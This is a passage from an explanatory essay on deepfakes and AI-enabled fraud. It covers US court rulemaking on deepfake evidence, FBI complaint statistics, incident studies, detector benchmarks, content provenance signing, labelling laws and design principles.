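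In May 2026 the committee decided that the rule was not needed yet. Its chair, Furman, explained in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that courts had faced few possible deepfakes and that only 15 judges in the survey had dealt with the issue. The committee would keep refining the text so that it could act quickly if that changed.

Capra had set out the case for publishing the draft at once. A draft approved for public comment that spring could not have taken effect before December 2028, and the committee could have withdrawn it if the comment period proved uneventful. Capra reported that most of the judges surveyed favoured a rule, but ten of the 15 who had faced a deepfake challenge opposed one.

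Many judges say they would apply the first step anyway. Of the judges who had never faced a challenge, 82% said they would want some initial showing before looking into it. But only eight of the 17 judges who described what they had actually done had asked for one.

The small number of challenges is some reason to wait, even though it is weak evidence of how many fakes reach juries, because Rule 901(c) would do nothing about a fake that nobody challenges. Capra's stronger argument was about the second step. A recording may now go to the jury even when the challenger has good evidence that it is fake, so there is less reason to object. A higher standard might bring more fakes to light.

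The committee planned to consult technologists and lawyers in the autumn about whether courts need the rule now, later or at all. PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* gave the date as 15 October 2026, and LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* described a symposium that month on whether the committee's two AI rules were necessary. No record of a decision seems to be public yet. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. If the committee instead approves the draft for comment in spring 2027, the rule would take effect on a similar timetable in December 2029 at the earliest, just before the year in which the IBM stories end.

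### The liar's dividend

Once jurors know that convincing deepfakes exist, a guilty person can call a genuine recording fake and hope to raise enough doubt, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Mendones was the only one of Capra's seven cases in which the court found that AI had produced the evidence. In DeMissie, Amyda and Burnley, the courts rejected claims that a recording was a deepfake. Those claims were not necessarily all lies, since people can sincerely misremember what they said, and judges can be wrong.

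The committee's main answer is the first step of Rule 901(c), which would prevent an unsupported accusation from triggering an inquiry. In its note, the committee also explains how judges can handle the broader argument that nobody can trust recordings any more. They can exclude evidence that would mainly confuse the jury, as a court did in 2019 when a defendant wanted to demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message. They can also stop lawyers from making baseless claims. In 2021, a court overturned a judgment for the defendant because the defence lawyer had called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured" without evidence.

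Judges don't always use these powers. The defendant in Amyda told the jury that the video was fake without substantiating the claim. In United States v. Martinez (2026), a federal judge in California refused a defendant's request to inspect wiretap equipment but left the defendant free to argue to the jury that the recordings were fabricated. Even when a judge is strict, jurors can still be influenced by what they have heard about deepfakes outside court.

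Canadian judges have received similar advice. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports that the council advises judges neither to accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists nor to dismiss it, but to look at the rest of the evidence. In R. v. Medow (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

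Requiring evidence before an inquiry also disadvantages honest people who can offer little except a denial. Of the eight US judges who had required an initial showing, two wanted expert evidence, which many people can't afford. Another would consider something closer to an alibi, such as proof that the person in a picture had never been to the place it showed. Jane could probably meet that kind of test with other guests' videos and testimony from people who have known her for years. But she would have to sue first, because the insurer can reject her claim without asking a judge.

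## Impersonation, and the defences the engineers expected

All three IBM stories involve finished works that somebody can examine at leisure. When the researchers asked how things could be worse, one engineer suggested that generative models might instead impersonate people in live conversation. Scammers already used a cruder version, in which a caller claims to be a distant relative in trouble abroad who needs money. Houde and colleagues also recorded the view that realistic speech would be harder to synthesise than background noise but could do much more damage.

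Speech soon became easier to fake. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a finance worker who sent $25 million to scammers who had used AI to impersonate several of the worker's colleagues on a video call.

Someone who faces a faked recording in court can look for an expert, but someone who gets a faked phone call has to decide within minutes, and the caller can answer their questions and pressure them. But they also have a simple defence that Jane, the patient in the insurance story, did not have. They can hang up and ring the relative's usual number, which works however good the imitation is.

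### What the FBI counted

The FBI first tracked AI as a category in its complaint figures for 2025. According to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million. That was 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses.

Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of this, or 71%. Scammers use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once, and to make videos in which celebrities or chief executives seem to recommend an investment. Calls from a supposed relative in distress cost victims just over $5 million, though it is unclear whether that figure covers only calls with cloned voices. The engineer was right about the danger of impersonation, but calls from supposedly stranded relatives have so far accounted for a small part of the recorded losses.

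Businesses reported losing $30 million to email fraud involving AI. They also encountered job applicants with fake voices, whose visible coughs and lip movements did not match the audio. Reported losses from AI-related employment fraud were only about $13 million, but the FBI thinks these applicants generally want access to the employer's computer network, and victims may struggle to estimate the cost of that access.

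The total could be too high or too low. A complaint counts as AI-related if it mentions AI, so the figure can include someone who lost their savings to a fund that falsely promised AI trading, even if the scammers used no AI. It leaves out victims who didn't notice the AI or never complained. The FBI argues that many victims must have been unaware of it, because total losses to investment fraud were more than $8 billion. That doesn't follow, since the gap between that total and the AI-related losses could also exist because most scammers didn't use AI.

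The breakdown is also incomplete. Each complaint is supposed to have one crime type, but the AI complaints listed by type add up to only 13,496, and their losses to about $799 million. The FBI doesn't explain the difference.

### Harms the paper left out

Marchal and colleagues, who worked at Google, gathered 191 cases of misuse from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. They found the reports with a tool that monitors social media, blogs and news sites, and with their own keyword searches. They then identified the tactics in each case and, where possible, the goal. Attempts to sway public opinion made up 27% of the total, making money from products and services 21%, scams and fraud 18%, and harassment 6%. (These are shares of 249 recorded uses of a tactic, because one case could involve several.)

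*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers 499 incidents from two public, manually reviewed databases. Two researchers classified each incident, recording up to two harms and every contributing failure. They found malicious use in 198 incidents (40%), impersonation or identity theft in 108 (22%), political manipulation in 95 (19%) and sexualisation in 46 (9%).

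The IBM researchers could reasonably leave out politics because they were writing about business, but their omission of sexual deepfakes is harder to defend. Most deepfake videos were already pornographic in 2019, and pornography is a business. Marchal and colleagues recorded 22 cases of someone making sexual images of adults without their consent, 11 of them for profit. People sold fake videos of celebrities or charged customers to "undress" someone in a photo. Eight other cases were harassment, which in this study included bullies making fake nudes of high school students.

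Detection and labelling, which the engineers hoped would prevent the worst, do little for these victims, because a fake nude can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake. The US Take It Down Act (2025) requires platforms to remove such images, but as Li and colleagues point out, it leaves the victim to ask for the removal.

The paper also left out harms that need no bad actor, because each misuse case started from someone who wanted to profit. Li and colleagues linked 56 incidents to AI stating falsehoods as facts. In one, a Canadian lawyer cited non-existent cases in a divorce dispute and said afterwards that she had not realised ChatGPT could invent them. The IBM researchers had imagined a forger bringing false evidence to court, but here the false material came from an unreliable program whose output the lawyer hadn't checked.

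Neither study can establish how common each harm is. Journalists are more likely to report a fake politician than a fake invoice, and covert operations may never come to light. When the outcome of an incident was unclear, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case. Their databases also record single events, so they would miss gradual harms such as the loss of art that several engineers feared. Political manipulation is the largest category in one study, but the FBI's figures have no category for it, largely because people don't file fraud complaints about propaganda.

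### Detectors and the arms race

The engineers expected a surge of research into detectors of machine-made content. They were also optimistic because more fakes would give developers more examples to train detectors on.

Detection works if future fakes resemble current ones, because a detector learns the traces that particular generators leave, for example in fine texture or in the movement between frames. The next generator may leave different traces. A forger can also test a fake against the available detectors and release only a version that passes.

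*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested both halves of the argument on videos, audio recordings and images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. It measured how often a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, where guessing would score 50%. One free video detector scored 96% on older test material but 63% on the new collection. An audio detector fell from nearly 100% to 43%.

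They then retrained the free detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The best classified 75% of videos and 86% of audio clips correctly. The best commercial products reached 78% for video, 89% for audio and 82% for images, all below the 90% or more that the researchers expected of trained human analysts. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, later reached 81% on the images by tuning a simple free detector better.

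More examples do help the detectors, but the retraining test was relatively easy because they learned from fakes that had circulated in the same year as those in the test.

In November 2026, *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reported a harder test of 18 research detectors. The researchers assembled 10,000 videos, about 70% of them fully or partly AI-made with recent tools, and compressed each one between one and 20 times to imitate reposting on social media. When the detectors were allowed to wrongly flag only 1% of genuine videos, the best caught 14% of the fakes, and 16 of the 18 caught 4% or less.

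Two separate problems weakened the detectors. One leading detector did worse on new generators and unfamiliar subjects even before any compression, which is the weak point in the engineers' argument. Another lost nearly all its ability to tell fakes from genuine videos within five rounds of compression. Training on more fakes won't fix that by itself, because compression erases the traces this detector relies on.

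Commercial detection tools vary widely. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 79 fake and 21 genuine images, chosen to be difficult. The best tool caught 99% of the fakes but wrongly flagged three of the genuine images. The weakest caught 25% of the fakes and flagged no genuine images. Twenty-one genuine images are too few to show that a tool rarely flags them wrongly, since one that wrongly flags 13% of genuine images would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 21 right.

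False alarms matter because most photos are genuine. Suppose that an insurer receives 10,000 photos, of which 1% are fake, and uses a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It flags 95 of the 100 fakes, but also 495 of the 9,900 genuine photos. The share of its alarms that are correct is

95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%.

Five out of six flagged customers would be honest. A stricter setting doesn't necessarily help. If the best detector tested by Liu and colleagues performed as well here as it did in their test, it would flag 14 fakes and 99 genuine items, so only 12% of its alarms would be correct. The 95% detector would be much more useful in a dispute where the item was as likely to be fake as genuine, because 95% of its alarms would then be correct. Detectors are therefore better for following up a suspicion than for screening everyone.

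### Watermarks, signatures and blockchains

The engineers thought that widespread watermarking and blockchains might make much of this detection unnecessary. A watermark is a signal in the content that software can find. Google's SynthID, for example, adds an imperceptible one to the output of an AI generator. Finding the signal is good evidence that the generator made the content, but content without it may be genuine or may come from a generator that adds no watermark.

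A provenance record works from the other end, by documenting where a file came from. The main standard is Content Credentials, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera that supports it can sign a photo at the moment of capture:

1. The camera computes a short code, or hash, from the image. Changing even one pixel would produce a different hash.
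2. It signs the hash, along with details such as the time, using a secret key stored in the camera.
3. It attaches the signature to the file, with a certificate that identifies the maker of the camera or the owner of the key.
4. Anyone can later recompute the hash and use a matching public key to check the signature. Editing software that supports the standard can add a signed entry for each change.

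A valid signature is strong evidence that nobody has altered the file since it was signed. It doesn't prove that the scene was real, because a forger could point the camera at a high-quality screen showing a fake. Someone might also extract the signing key and use it to sign a fake file.

A missing record proves very little. Most older cameras never made one, a screenshot doesn't copy it, and platforms have often deleted attached data when they compress an upload. The wedding video in Jane's story would probably have had no record even if a guest had really filmed it. If nearly every phone signed its videos and every platform kept the signatures, an unsigned video would deserve suspicion, but that is a long way off. Deshmukh and colleagues note that these schemes depend on voluntary adoption and offer no protection against unmarked content.

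Partial adoption could even do harm. Lin, Lin and colleagues warn in *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) that if platforms label only some fakes, users may trust everything without a label.

The engineers also hoped that blockchains would provide "immutable metadata to prove originality". A blockchain is a list of records shared by many computers, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. Someone can store a file's hash there and show years later that the file existed by a certain date and has not changed since. But if the person who faked Jane's video had registered it, the blockchain would show only that the insurer's copy was unaltered, not that the video was real.

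The date can still be useful. If the passenger in the murder story had registered the recording from the station that night, a forger would have had to make it within hours of the crime, before knowing what the investigation would find.

### Labelling laws

Most of the engineers thought that some combination of technology, regulation and legislation could prevent the worst. Several governments have since made labels compulsory.

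China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025. AI services must embed hidden data in the files they generate and add visible labels where the content could mislead people. Platforms must check files for the hidden data and warn users about content that seems AI-generated.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark the output of their generators in a form that software can read. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter duties for obviously artistic or satirical work. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these rules were to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission later proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add the marks.

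California postponed its AI Transparency Act from January to August 2026. The Act requires the largest AI providers to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, let users add a visible label, and offer a free tool for checking content. From 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data in a file and may not knowingly remove it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users add this data to what they capture. This is close to what the engineers suggested for personal devices.

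A scammer will not label a fake voluntarily, so these laws help mainly when the tool labels it automatically. They may help fairly often, because Marchal and colleagues found that most misuse relied on easily available tools and took little technical skill, and people who abuse a popular app may not bother to remove its marks. But a skilled forger can switch off the marking by using a model that anyone may download and alter. In the incidents that Li and colleagues studied, every "undressing" tool whose origin they could establish used such a model.

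### Teaching people to spot fakes

Many of the engineers mentioned education. They hoped that people who knew about fakes and could detect them would spread fewer. The evidence on detection is discouraging. Liu and colleagues showed 22 of their clips to 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists. The viewers were right 55% of the time, the same score they would have got by calling every clip fake. They missed more than half of the fakes and wrongly flagged about a third of the genuine clips. The specialists did no better than the students.

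This test didn't measure the effect of training, which might have improved the scores. But lessons in spotting visual flaws will quickly go out of date as generators improve. They may also make people more suspicious of genuine videos, which would increase the liar's dividend.

Checking where something came from looks more promising. The analysts who labelled the 2024 collection for Chandra and colleagues looked for flaws, but they also searched for the original source, compared clips with the full-length footage and consulted fact-checkers. When a second analyst rechecked a sample of their work, one called an item real and the other fake in only about 2% of videos and a smaller share of audio clips and images. Both analysts could still have been wrong about an item they agreed on, and the analysts set aside items they couldn't settle. Still, ordinary people can learn some of these habits,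 such as ringing a relative back.

### From stories to design principles

Some of the IBM researchers later gave product designers part of the job of preventing harm. In 2023 Weisz, Muller and Houde, with their colleague Jessica He, published *Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*. Six of its seven principles are about making generative AI usable, for example by helping people explore several outputs and understand that these may be imperfect. The seventh is to design against harms, including hazardous output, misuse and the displacement of workers.

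Weisz, He, Muller and three others revised the list in *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2024). The first of its six principles is to design responsibly, which means studying the needs of the people involved, resolving conflicts between their values, limiting or revealing unexpected behaviour, and testing and monitoring for harm to users.

Unlike the people in the IBM stories, designers can change a product before anyone abuses it. For example, a voice-cloning service could require proof that the speaker has consented. But the designers of MakeMyStory would have had no interest in preventing misuse, because they were selling a tool for it. Testing for harm to users would also miss many victims, because Li and colleagues found that most incidents hurt people who, like Jane, had not been using the AI.
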